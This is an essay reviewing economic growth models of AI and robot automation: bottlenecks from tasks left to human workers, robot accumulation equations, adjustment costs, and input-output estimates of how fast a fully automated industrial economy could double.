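- If machines keep improving as they have across US private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend.
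- If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

(An infinite income is a sign that the equations have stopped describing anything real, but it does mark where growth runs away.)

Jones and Tonetti's model does not label tasks as physical or cognitive, but in one variant machines can never do 3% of tasks. Their examples of tasks likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The 3% limit makes no visible difference for 75 years in the slow run, but it determines whether growth explodes in the fast run. Permanent limits on robots therefore matter mainly to people who already expect very fast progress.

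The fast run also makes an optimistic assumption about physical machines. It takes its rate of improvement from the computer industry, and machines such as cranes are unlikely to improve that quickly. The historical measurements are uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines took over in which year, and they themselves call this measurement "heroic". From it they conclude that machines at private businesses have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

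Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. That seems right when the elasticity is 0.3, but it is much less obvious at 0.6.

### Models in which compute does all the work

All these ceilings disappear if computation can do the physical tasks too. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where such an economy ends up. The amount of any kind of work is

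X = L + Q/α

where L is human labor, Q is the computation devoted to that work, and α is the computation needed to replace one unit of labor. This is essentially GATE's rule for digital workers. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that total computation grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at its present level without limiting growth. Restrepo proves that machines eventually take over some or all of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind while the computation used for the others kept growing, the value of that work would rise until it became worthwhile to use some computation for it. From then on, output grows at the same rate as computation, wages can't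 exceed the cost of the computation that would replace the worker, and labor's share of income approaches zero.

Restrepo deals with physical work in a single paragraph. He assumes that computers can control machines where a task requires it, and suggests reading Q as a bundle of energy and computation. These assumptions matter because his examples of bottlenecks include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. If Q meant chips alone and computation grew 2.5-fold a year, the supply of houses would eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. Reading Q as a bundle avoids this absurd result, but output then grows only as fast as the whole bundle, so we can no longer forecast economic growth from the trend in chip production.

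The same omission affects his account of the transition. In one version, society has the algorithms but must wait for enough computation, so automation proceeds gradually from the tasks that need the least computation to those that need the most. In the other, computation is plentiful, and each task is automated abruptly when someone finds the algorithm for it. Physical work could easily follow a third path, in which the algorithm and the computation exist but automation must wait for the machines.

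Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives physical tasks a higher α. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, can take enormous computation, while things they find hard, such as mathematics, take comparatively little. In Bara's example, an hour of cognitive work costs 10^14 FLOP and an hour of physical work costs 10^21. The economy needs 10^9 hours of labor a year and starts with 10^22 FLOP a year, which grows by about 22% annually (g = 0.2 in continuous time). Machines can take over a task once computation reaches α × L, so the dates are:

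- Cognitive: ln(10^23 / 10^22) / 0.2 = 11.5 years
- Physical: ln(10^30 / 10^22) / 0.2 = 92 years

The lag between cognitive and physical automation is ln(α_p/α_c)/g, where α_p and α_c are the computation that physical and cognitive tasks require and g is the growth rate of computation. With a ratio α_p/α_c of 10^7 and g of 0.2, the lag is 81 years. If computation grows 2.5-fold a year, it is about 18 years. The ratio of 10^7 is at the top of the range that Bara's sources support. He cites 10^11 to 10^13 operations per second for reasoning and 10^15 to 10^18 for dexterous robots, so the ratio could be as low as 100. The lag would then be 23 years at the slower growth rate and 5 at the faster one.

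The dates are less reliable than the lag. The example's labor supply of 10^9 hours is only about 500,000 full-time workers, roughly the workforce of one large city. The example also seems to have a mistake in its units. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations per second, but the example uses 10^22 per year, and a year has about 32 million seconds. The table shows the effect of correcting each problem, using a world workforce of 3.5 billion.

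| Version of the example | Cognitive tasks | Physical tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 11.5 years | 92 years |
| Computation grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| World workforce | 56 years | 136 years |
| Starting computation of 10^22 per second | already possible | 6 years |
| World workforce and 10^22 per second | already possible | 50 years |
| All three changes | already possible | 11 years |

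The physical date ranges from 6 to 136 years, which is too wide to be very useful as a forecast. The corrected cognitive date is wrong, because the world had that much computation in 2025 and AI could not do all cognitive work. The obstacle must have been missing algorithms, as in Restrepo's second transition, but Bara's formula for the dates includes only computation.

In this example, an hour of robot work requires 10^21 FLOP but no physical capital such as an arm, battery or factory. Bara does let α be infinite for some physical tasks, to represent limits such as energy, and proves that workers then keep a fixed share of income forever. But his proof uses an elasticity of one, which removes the ceiling on output. With that elasticity, output in the two-task example would grow by about 10% a year indefinitely while the same 500,000 people did all the physical work. With an elasticity below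 one, output would stop growing, and nearly all income would go to physical workers and the owners of their equipment.

### Fast growth below the ceiling

Output can grow very fast for some years even if it has a ceiling. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in GATE's default run, world growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They consider the default far too aggressive, so they also ran the model with all three of its add-ons, including one that prevents displaced workers from ever changing tasks. The simulated economy still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

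Those 40% could all be cognitive tasks, since purely digital activities take up nearly half of US labor time. The result therefore does not depend on robots, which makes it a good argument against the view that physical bottlenecks rule out a boom. It is weaker evidence of how long the boom would last. If automation stopped at 40% and nobody changed tasks, output could reach at most 1.7 times that of an economy without AI, or 2.2 times if capital kept up. An economy growing 12% a year would reach those limits in five to seven years. In GATE, growth continues because automation continues, and automation soon has to include physical tasks. Potlogea and Ho find that growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of tasks, which is more than the digital share.

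*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, took a similar middle position. It concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, and it listed physical bottlenecks among the open questions.

A different reply is that people could do far more physical work than they do now if AI told them how. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Rose Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing cameras and microphones while AI advises each of them in real time and reorganizes whole factories. They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold before robots take over, from three sources:

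- AI makes each worker about twice as productive. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and US laborers' pay ranges from $13 to $26 an hour.
- AI makes each organization about three times as productive, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- Former office workers roughly double the number of manual workers.

The product is twelve, which they round to ten. The first two factors probably overlap. A top firm is productive partly because it hires good workers and buys them good equipment, and advice through a headset provides neither. Some of the gap between workers also comes from strength and years of practice, so a novice who knows where each brick should go will still lay it slowly. The pay range is weak evidence too, since wages differ between cities for reasons unrelated to output.

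The third factor is the same movement of workers that raised the ceiling from 2.9 to 5.8, so multiplying the tenfold gain by that ceiling would count the movement twice. The first two factors also overlap with the ceiling, because unlimited cognitive work already includes unlimited planning, supervision and advice. With all of that, the production function implies that the same physical workers can produce 2.9 times as much when capital keeps up, compared with six times in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. If everyone moves into physical work, the figures are 5.8 and twelve.

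The factor-of-two disagreement is much smaller than it first appears. Their sixfold gain would follow if half of all tasks were physical and the elasticity were about 0.72, which is within the range of estimates (0.45 to 0.87) behind GATE's default. Their figure is therefore high but not absurd. They also expect the gain to happen only once and to be limited by human efficiency, after which further growth needs robots.

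### Could a shortage of physical work delay cognitive automation?

In the models discussed so far, the date when AI can do every cognitive task does not depend on physical work. It could in a model where investors choose how much to spend on computation, because a physical bottleneck lowers the return on computation. None of these models simulates that effect directly, so what follows is an inference from their formulas.

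In the economy with half physical tasks, fixed capital and no movement of workers, the first tenfold increase in cognitive work raises output by 63%, the second by 17% and the third by 4%. At GATE's initial world output of $110 trillion, these increases are worth about $70 trillion, $30 trillion and $8 trillion a year. If AI could also do physical tasks, the later increases would be worth far more, and investors would have reason to pay for them.

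This drop in returns mostly affects spending on running more copies of AI. Training AI to do another cognitive task remains valuable up to the last one, because each task left to people is also a bottleneck. With unlimited AI work on a share f of tasks, output in this economy is 1/(1 − f), so going from 30% to 40% adds 0.24 times the original output, and going from 40% to 50% adds 0.33. If the only tasks left are ones that training cannot automate, the return on further training falls to almost nothing. Investors who foresaw that limit would still want to reach it, but they would spend less up front than investors who expected AI to take over everything.

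One of Potlogea and Ho's simulations comes closest to a test. They assumed that the planner in GATE faces a 50% chance that automation can never exceed 30% of tasks, and that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. Initial AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. The research assumption alone had barely changed investment, so doubt about automation probably caused most of the fall. But the simulation still included a 50% chance of full automation, and a firm limit at 50% of tasks might have a larger or smaller effect.

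A cut from 24% to 15% would not delay cognitive automation by much, since it is only about a fifth of an order of magnitude. If training runs shrank in proportion, and effective compute otherwise grew by half an order of magnitude a year, as in the simple version of Davidson's calculation, the delay would be about five months. The delay would be considerably longer if disappointing returns stopped spending from growing at all, because only cheaper chips and better algorithms would then make training runs larger.

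## Growth models in which robots must be built

All those ceilings come from work that only people can do. If robots can do it too, output depends on how fast investment can supply the robots. A single equation describes this:

change in R per year = sY/p − δR

R is the number of working robots, Y is yearly output, s is the share of output that people invest in robots, p is the price of a robot, and δ is the fraction of robots that wear out each year.

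### From diminishing returns to steady growth

Suppose first that robots are only tools for a fixed number of workers, like the cranes and mixers on the building site. With L workers and GATE's exponents, output is Y = A R^0.35 L^0.65, and the robot stock grows at the rate

(sA/p) × (L/R)^0.65 − δ

Every tenfold increase in robots per worker divides the first term by about 4.5. Eventually, new robots only replace those that wear out, and growth stops unless technology improves.

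Now suppose that a robot can do everything a worker does. Output becomes Y = A(L + R), where A is what one worker or one robot produces in a year. Once robots far outnumber workers, the stock grows at the rate

sA/p − δ

This rate no longer depends on R, so the robot stock grows by the same percentage every year. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and adds $30,000 a year to output, investors put 40% of output into robots, and 10% of robots wear out each year. The stock then grows by 24% − 10% = 14% a year and doubles in a little over five years.

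These prices are invented, but the growth rate is sensitive to them. If each robot also needs $50,000 of tools and floor space that wear out equally fast, the cost of adding one doubles and the growth rate falls from 14% to 2%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023), concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. The equation supports this only if robots are cheap compared with what they produce.

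*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a model that Hanson announced in 1998. Output depends on labor, ordinary computers and all other capital. Labor is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Before such machines become affordable, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If some jobs stay exclusively human, it doubles every 27 months.

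Most of that acceleration comes from the falling price of the machines. Hanson assumes that it halves every two years, as computer prices then did, so the same investment buys more and more machines. If ordinary computers keep getting cheaper but workers are replaced by robots whose price stays constant, his equations give growth of about 7% a year, and the economy doubles roughly every nine years. If robot prices fall by 10% a year, it doubles in just under four years.

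Hanson calls his estimates conservative, partly because he assumes diminishing returns even when all inputs increase together. But he also assumes that any kind of capital can be produced instantly and never wears out. He mentions bodies only in remarking that a simulated human brain could do physical tasks if it had a well-engineered android body. His doubling time of 18 months therefore applies to an economy where capital can be built without delay and robots get cheaper as fast as chips do.

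### Robots and ordinary machinery

Robots also need buildings, vehicles and other machines to work with. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, give robots and ordinary capital separate equations of motion. In their main model, robots and people together supply labor services, which combine with ordinary capital to produce output. The elasticity of substitution between robots and people is at least 2.5, so robots replace workers easily. The elasticity between labor services and ordinary capital is only 0.5, so even many robots can't make up for a lack of ordinary capital such as warehouses. A plain-language IMF article (2016) describes the resulting feedback, in which robot shelf stockers make warehouses more useful, investors build more warehouses, and these keep additional robots productive.

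In one scenario, robots gradually become three times as productive, and the elasticity of substitution between robots and people is 2.5. Output and ordinary capital both eventually rise by 71%, while the robot stock grows almost ninefold. If ordinary capital stays fixed, output rises by only 21%. With an elasticity of 10 and a much smaller improvement in robots, output rises by 202%, or by 12% if ordinary capital stays fixed. Most of the extra output in both cases therefore depends on building more ordinary capital.

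The transition is slow. Investors at first move money out of ordinary capital and into robots, so the stock of ordinary capital shrinks by 4% in the first five years and takes 14 years to recover. Wages stay below their starting level for 20 years, because robots compete with workers before the buildings and machines that would make workers more valuable are in place. In the long run wages rise by 24%, although labor's share of income falls from 61% to 44%.

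Leaving some tasks to people does not speed this up. When Berg and colleagues let displaced workers move freely into tasks that robots can't do, output in the same scenario rises by 45% instead of 71%, and the period of low wages lasts 27 years. Workers fare much worse if robots replace only low-skilled labor. In three such runs, low-skilled wages fall by 26% to 56% while output grows by 30% to 105%.

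These results are less informative about physical robots than the word "robots" suggests. Berg and colleagues use it to mean a combination of computers, AI, data, networks, sensors and motors, and they set its initial size to match the share of information technology in the US capital stock. They know of no statistical estimates of how easily robots replace people, so they try elasticities from 2.5 upwards. The sequence does apply to physical robots, with robots coming first and the equipment around them catching up over decades.

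If robots are perfect substitutes for people, growth never stops, a case Berg and colleagues call a singularity. In their example, wages end up permanently 13.4% lower while the income of capital owners rises without limit. But this growth can be slow. With the parameters they list, their formula gives a long-run growth rate of about 1% a year, or 2.2% if expanding capital quickly cost nothing extra. The economy would otherwise not grow at all, but both rates are far below Hanson's 45%.

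Growth is limited in this example because machines return only about 15% of their price a year. Investors in the model require 6% for waiting, and another 5% covers depreciation. Their consumption grows by half a percentage point for each point of return above that 11%. For growth of 30% a year, machines would have to return 71% of their price annually, even without adjustment costs. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore depend on machines that can do all the work and also pay for themselves in a year or two.

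Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested economic data for signs that machines are about to take over production and concluded that a singularity is not near. He thinks the crucial question is how easily information and computing can replace conventional inputs. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, describes two of the tests, which are whether productivity growth is speeding up (it has slowed down) and whether capital's share of income is approaching 100%.

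The capital-share test is reasonable, but it gives little advance warning. In Berg and colleagues' 71% scenario, capital's share rises only from 39% to 43% in the first ten years, although robots have by then made about four fifths of their eventual productivity gain. A forecaster who waited for the share to approach 100% would notice the change decades late. Berg and colleagues also object that Nordhaus's model in effect lumps ordinary capital together with labor, which leads him to assume that machines replace workers only with difficulty and so to expect wages to rise strongly.

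### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens when automation becomes technically possible faster than capital can accumulate. They order tasks by the computation a machine needs to do them. A frontier moves along this order as computing improves, and capital can do every task behind it. With the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, they simulate four scenarios:

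- In business as usual, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep pace.
- In the baseline scenario, machines can do all tasks after 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation, and growth settles at 18% a year.
- In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
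- In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks to people. Wages collapse, but around year nine capital has caught up and they start to rise again.

The model's starting economy has 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labor, and machines can do 61% of tasks. If capital never grows, automating more tasks spreads the same capital over more of them, while workers crowd into the rest. Once machines can do 82% of tasks (4.6/5.6), a worker is worth no more than a unit of capital, and the wage has fallen to about 36% of its starting level. Automating the remaining 18% adds nothing to output, because no idle capital is left to do those tasks. Going from 61% to full automation raises output by only 31%, and any further increase has to come from new capital.

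The 18% growth rate depends on an assumption about how much capital can produce. Korinek and Suh derive the rate as (A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2. A is the yearly output of one unit of capital when machines do everything, ρ is how much people discount the future, δ is depreciation, and η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. An A of 0.5 means that machines produce half their own value every year without human help. In GATE's starting data, the world's capital produces about 24% of its value a year, with the help of billions of workers. With an A of 0.24, growth after full automation would be about 5%.

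Slower capital growth also makes wages more likely to collapse. Suppose difficult tasks never run out, but the share left to people shrinks by 10% a year. If capital can grow by 18% a year, wages in the model eventually rise by 16% a year, because abundant machines make the remaining human work very valuable. If capital can grow by only 5% a year, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, and wages collapse.

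Korinek and Suh also order physical tasks by the computation they require. They justify this briefly by citing Moravec's paradox, with the example of walking over uneven ground. In a footnote, they promise a version of the model that treats physical and cognitive tasks separately, but they don't include one in the paper's extensions section. They only remark there that advances in robotics will probably affect manual jobs in much the same way.

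Moravec's paradox is a good reason to place walking late in the order of automation, but the model has no separate step for building robots' legs. Its capital includes computing hardware, robots, power plants and factories, all interchangeable, much as in GATE.

One of their extensions removes this assumption. Capital is specific to a task, and nobody can build it until the task is technically automatable. If a group of tasks becomes automatable all at once, people keep doing them at first because the machines don't exist yet. All investment then goes into the new machines. Wages fall until machines have taken over the entire group, then rise as further investment makes the remaining human work more productive.

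Korinek and Suh apply this extension to computing hardware, but it suits robots at least as well. Slow accumulation lowers wages when capital is interchangeable, but in this extension it protects them, at least at first, because bricklayers, for example, can't be replaced until bricklaying robots are built.

Scarce natural resources could also end the steady growth that robots make possible. In another extension, Korinek and Suh add an input that nobody can produce, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years. The economy eventually stops accumulating capital because the fixed input brings back the diminishing returns that labor caused before robots could replace it.

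### Data from working machines

New machines also produce data, which AI developers can use to improve all machines. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model this feedback in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, each task generates data as people or machines do it, and the data makes machines more productive at that task and sometimes at related ones. But data that helps an AI system build financial models is of little use to a surgical robot.

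With a fixed amount of capital, automation is slow in the long run even when it eventually reaches every task. The share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, it would halve between year 10 and year 20, and again by year 40. Once investors can also add capital, Farboodi and colleagues prove that output becomes infinite in finite time, even if capital wears out quickly and extra data helps less and less, but wages still stagnate.

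A simplified version with a single task shows why the combination is so powerful. Output is K√D, where K is the number of machines and D is the stock of data, and both start at one. Each unit of output adds one unit of data. When machines can accumulate, all output also goes into new machines, and none wear out.

- With data alone, output is 1 + t/2 after t years. It doubles in two years and rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.
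- With machines alone, output is e^t. It grows at a constant rate and is 7.4 times its starting level after two years.
- With both, output is 1/(1 − t/2)^3, which becomes infinite after two years.

Data or machines alone give finite output at every date. Together they raise the growth rate, because more machines collect more data, and better data makes each new machine more productive. For physical tasks, a shortage of robots also limits the data robots can collect, so slow manufacturing could delay both when robots become capable of a task and when enough of them are doing it.

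### Two ways to represent a delay

Korinek and Suh list adjustment costs among the next steps for their model, and Hanson assumes that capital arrives instantly. Economists have two standard ways to represent slower construction. A time-to-build delay is a fixed period between paying for a machine and using it. An adjustment cost raises the price of machines but lets them arrive right away.

In the earlier example, an economy has ten thousand capable robots and needs ten million. Suppose that each year buyers spend 110% of the value of the existing robots on new ones, and 10% of robots wear out. If robots ordered in one year start work in the next, the number doubles annually and passes ten million in year 10. The table shows how delays change that date and what happens if buyers double their budget.

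| Kind of delay | Year in which robots pass ten million | With twice the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the first year | 10 | 7 |
| One extra year between order and delivery | 16 | 11 |
| Mild adjustment cost | 14 | 9 |
| Both the extra year and the mild cost | 20 | 14 |
| Steep adjustment cost | 38 | 27 |

One extra year of waiting for robots to arrive postpones the date by six years. Robots that arrive later bring in income later, so buyers place their next order later, and the delay repeats with every generation of robots. A one-time delay, such as a year to build the first factory, would postpone the date by one year.

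The mild cost uses GATE's formula for ordinary capital, x + x²/2, except that x is the ratio of new robots to existing robots alone. A budget of 1.10 buys new robots equal to 79% of the existing stock, so the stock grows by 69% a year after wear.

The steep cost is the one Berg and colleagues use for robots, with a parameter 40 times the one GATE uses for ordinary capital. It applies only to growth beyond replacement, so expanding the stock by a fraction n costs n + 20n², plus 0.10 to replace worn-out robots. A budget of 1.10 therefore expands the stock by 20%. Doubling the number of robots in one year would cost 21 times the normal price.

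Berg and colleagues admit that this setting is a semi-educated guess, so the 20 years of low wages in their main model depend partly on a number that nobody has measured. In the version where some tasks stay human, cutting the cost for robots to a tenth and the cost for ordinary capital to a fifth shortened the period of low wages only from 27 to 21 years, but wages fell further because the robots arrived sooner.

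The choice between a delay and an adjustment cost matters most when growth is extremely fast. In the single-task example with data and machines, any fixed delivery time, even a week, prevents output from becoming infinite in finite time. With a one-week delay, today's machines depend on last week's output, which was finite, so growth can speed up only from one delivery to the next. An adjustment cost like the two in the table still allows output to become infinite in finite time, because output soon grows enough to cover the higher price of each new machine.

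## Growth rates calculated from industrial accounts

Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18% a year depends on an assumption about how much machines can produce. A few researchers have used government accounts of what each industry owns, buys and makes to calculate how fast automated industry could reproduce itself. They get a doubling time of about a year, compared with four years at 18% growth.

### One factory

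Suppose a fully automated factory makes the same kinds of equipment and buildings that it consists of. If all of its output goes into expansion, it grows at the rate

g = v − δ

Here v is net output per unit of capital, and δ is yearly wear, as in the robot equation. Net output is the value of what the factory makes in a year minus the value of the materials and energy it uses up, and capital is the value of its equipment and buildings. A $100 million factory with a net output of $60 million and 10% wear grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. New equipment can start producing within the year, so growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is 0.69/g, or 1.4 years.

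In GATE, the world's capital would take almost five years to double even if nobody consumed anything. But much of that capital is housing, shops and offices, which an economy of robots would not need to copy.

Davidson and Hadshar apply the idea to US manufacturing alone, in the same Forethought note that discusses AI-directed labor. They cite the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, for $5.4 trillion of physical capital and $2.6 trillion of value added (output minus purchased materials and services) in 2022. At that rate, manufacturing takes 2.1 years to produce value added equal to its capital. If all of it were continuously reinvested, the capital would double in 1.4 years, or in 1.8 years with 10% annual wear. Their rounded figure of two years is therefore close enough.

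Davidson and Hadshar's calculation leaves out the cost of labor, which they estimate very roughly at half of the total, and the cost of the robots that would replace it. They expect day-and-night operation to more than make up for these omissions. They then divide the doubling time by two to four because they expect superhuman AI to run the factories better, and arrive at about one year or less. That factor is a guess about future management, and without it the doubling time calculated from the accounts is closer to two years.

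Their second method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US laborer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average pace would earn $240,000, and if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. (The note's summary table prints both doubling-time ratios upside down, and its text gives the manufacturing figures in billions. The BEA's total for all private equipment and structures is about $27 trillion, so they must be trillions.)

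Davidson and Hadshar explain that five months is too short. The price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the robot factory, because an ordinary manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, each new factory has to pay for itself in about one year, so the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. If $10,000 of the robot's $100,000 price pays for the factory, the robot would then cost $190,000 and take nine and a half months to pay off. Building factories quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, but replacing engineers and managers with cheap AI labor brings it back to about one year or less.

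Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the first. They give their overall conclusion as about a year in one place and as "a few years, rather than months or decades" in another.

### Many industries

A real factory is built partly from things that other businesses make. It buys steel from a mill, which buys power from a utility, which buys turbines from another factory. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a network can grow.

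A hypothetical economy has two industries, one that makes machines and one that puts up buildings. The table shows the capital each needs for every $1 of yearly output.

| Output | Machines needed | Buildings needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 a year of machines | $1 | $2 |
| $1 a year of buildings | $1 | none |

Let m be the yearly output of machines and b the yearly output of buildings. The economy needs a stock of m + b in machines and 2m in buildings. If nothing wears out and both stocks grow at the same rate g, then

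m = g(m + b)

b = g(2m)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 2g² + g = 1, so g = 0.5 and b = m. The economy grows fastest when it makes equal amounts of machines and buildings, and it then doubles every 1.4 years. With $200 of each, it makes $100 of each per year.

Early growth also depends on the starting mix of machines and buildings. An economy with $200 of machines but $100 of buildings can make only $50 of machines a year. It has to use most of its machines for construction at first, and it reaches the maximum rate only after the buildings have caught up.

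With hundreds of industries, the equation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is the list of every industry's output. The table A gives the goods that each industry uses up, such as steel and electricity, per dollar of output. D gives what it needs to replace worn-out capital, and K gives the capital it must hold. Whatever remains after Ax and Dx goes into growth. Von Neumann's rate is the g for which some positive mix of outputs satisfies the equation, and a computer finds it as an eigenvalue. In the small example, A and D are zero and K is the table above.

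### A doubling every year

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applies this method to the BEA's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that no other technology improves. He concludes that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included.

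Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), bases the calculation on the 398 industries that appear in the tables as both buyers and sellers, and adds two new industries, one for robots and one for computing. A $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers because it can work around the clock, and a $425,000 share of a data center replaces about 130. The table shows the doubling times, in years, implied by Binder's growth rates. Each row builds on the one above.

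| What the calculation includes | Current operating hours | Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption of a little under half of output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

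A doubling in about a year requires longer operating hours and almost no consumption. Binder's article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That figure seems to leave out construction delays and costlier mining, because the series gives about 26 months at a similar saving rate when it includes both, even with plants running around the clock.

The economy doubles much faster than GATE's because it produces a very different mix of goods from today's economy. Machinery rises from 1.1% of production to 17%, construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to almost 7%, while consumer goods nearly vanish. Robots are only 1.4% of output and data centers 0.5%. By Binder's figures, a robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy can't double that quickly because nearly everything that has to be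 built to double it is other machinery, buildings and materials.

Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. For a single industry, the growth rate with a delay of L years between making capital and using it is

g = B × e^(−gL)

where B is the rate without any delay. If B is 0.79 and L is half a year, g is 0.59, and the doubling time lengthens from 0.9 to 1.2 years. Binder's full model gives almost the same result.

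He also ran the calculation for other rich countries, using coarser tables. He sets aside Ireland and Britain because their data are unreliable. If labor is free and plants keep their current hours, doubling takes 1.8 years with German methods, 1.0 with French methods and 1.3 on average. The result is therefore not peculiar to American industry.

### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

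Today's economy is a long way from that mix, like the two-industry economy that starts with too few buildings. Binder begins with a simple model. Investors put a fraction f of GDP into a new automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

years, where k is the amount of capital per unit of yearly output. Binder gets about five years if investors put in 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and about twelve if they put in only 0.1%. Illustrative values of 0.6 for g and 3 for k come close to both results. If g is only 0.3, because the new sector pays out half its income, the five years become about seven.

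The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces this with a model of 71 industries. A planner decides each industry's output and investment, while consumption stays at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital. Binder uses them as the best single measure of the economy's size.

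If all plants run around the clock and new capital works immediately, utilities double in 2.4 years. With a 50% savings rate and a construction delay of half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With a 30% savings rate, roughly today's, and a delay of one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't shorten the doubling time, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb the money any faster. Scrapping houses and shops for their materials would shorten it by a few months at most.

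Binder's summary of four to five years seems reasonable for a country that operates like this, but it depends heavily on the assumption about operating hours. On current hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with no construction delays and no growth in consumption. The model also starts with mature automation, so any time investors need to notice the opportunity, or builders need to learn automated construction, must be added. But some of the shift toward machinery and power may happen before AI can do all the work, which would shorten the wait.

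### Can AI run all the machinery?

All of these timelines start when AI can operate every machine the growing economy needs. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot, since remote work demands real-time control and spatial reasoning. He adds that the hardware is good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have no sense of touch.

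These examples are good evidence that a crude hand can do skilled work under a good controller, but weaker evidence that it can do all of that work or do it at a normal pace. Pace does not matter much. A robot that cost $75,000 and worked at a quarter of the assumed speed would be ten times more expensive per unit of work than assumed. Binder tested a tenfold cost increase for both robot bodies and computing, and on current hours the doubling time rose only from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

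Tasks that robots can't do at all are a bigger problem. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. He expects someone to have automated it by then. His reply works only if nearly all the displaced workers take up the remaining task. If a quarter of them did, its workforce would grow from 5% of all workers to about 29%, enough for production to grow less than sixfold. If a third of the work still needed people, production could only triple, even if every displaced worker switched to it.

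Moorhouse interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Commenting on a forum copy of the interview, Vasco Grilo wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair, and Binder concedes part of it. He says that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. His result can therefore only help estimate how long the buildup would take after full automation, and can't support an early date for full automation itself.

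### Old machines and hidden industries

Another problem is how the accounts value capital. Binder uses the BEA's net stock, which counts an old machine at its depreciated value. But a ten-year-old lathe valued at half price may still make nearly as many parts as a new one. An economy that doubles every year has to buy almost all of its lathes new, so it could need more capital per unit of output than the ratio calculated from the accounts. Binder's description of the method mentions no correction for this.

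The effect could be large. In von Neumann's equation, if every industry needs 1.5 times as much capital and replacement spending stays the same, g falls by a third. At current hours and with free labor, the doubling time would rise from 1.1 to 1.7 years. The factor of 1.5 is illustrative, and there would be no bias if machines lost productive capacity as fast as they lost value. Some measured depreciation reflects obsolescence, which would not occur in an economy with fixed technology, so including it makes the calculated growth rate too low.

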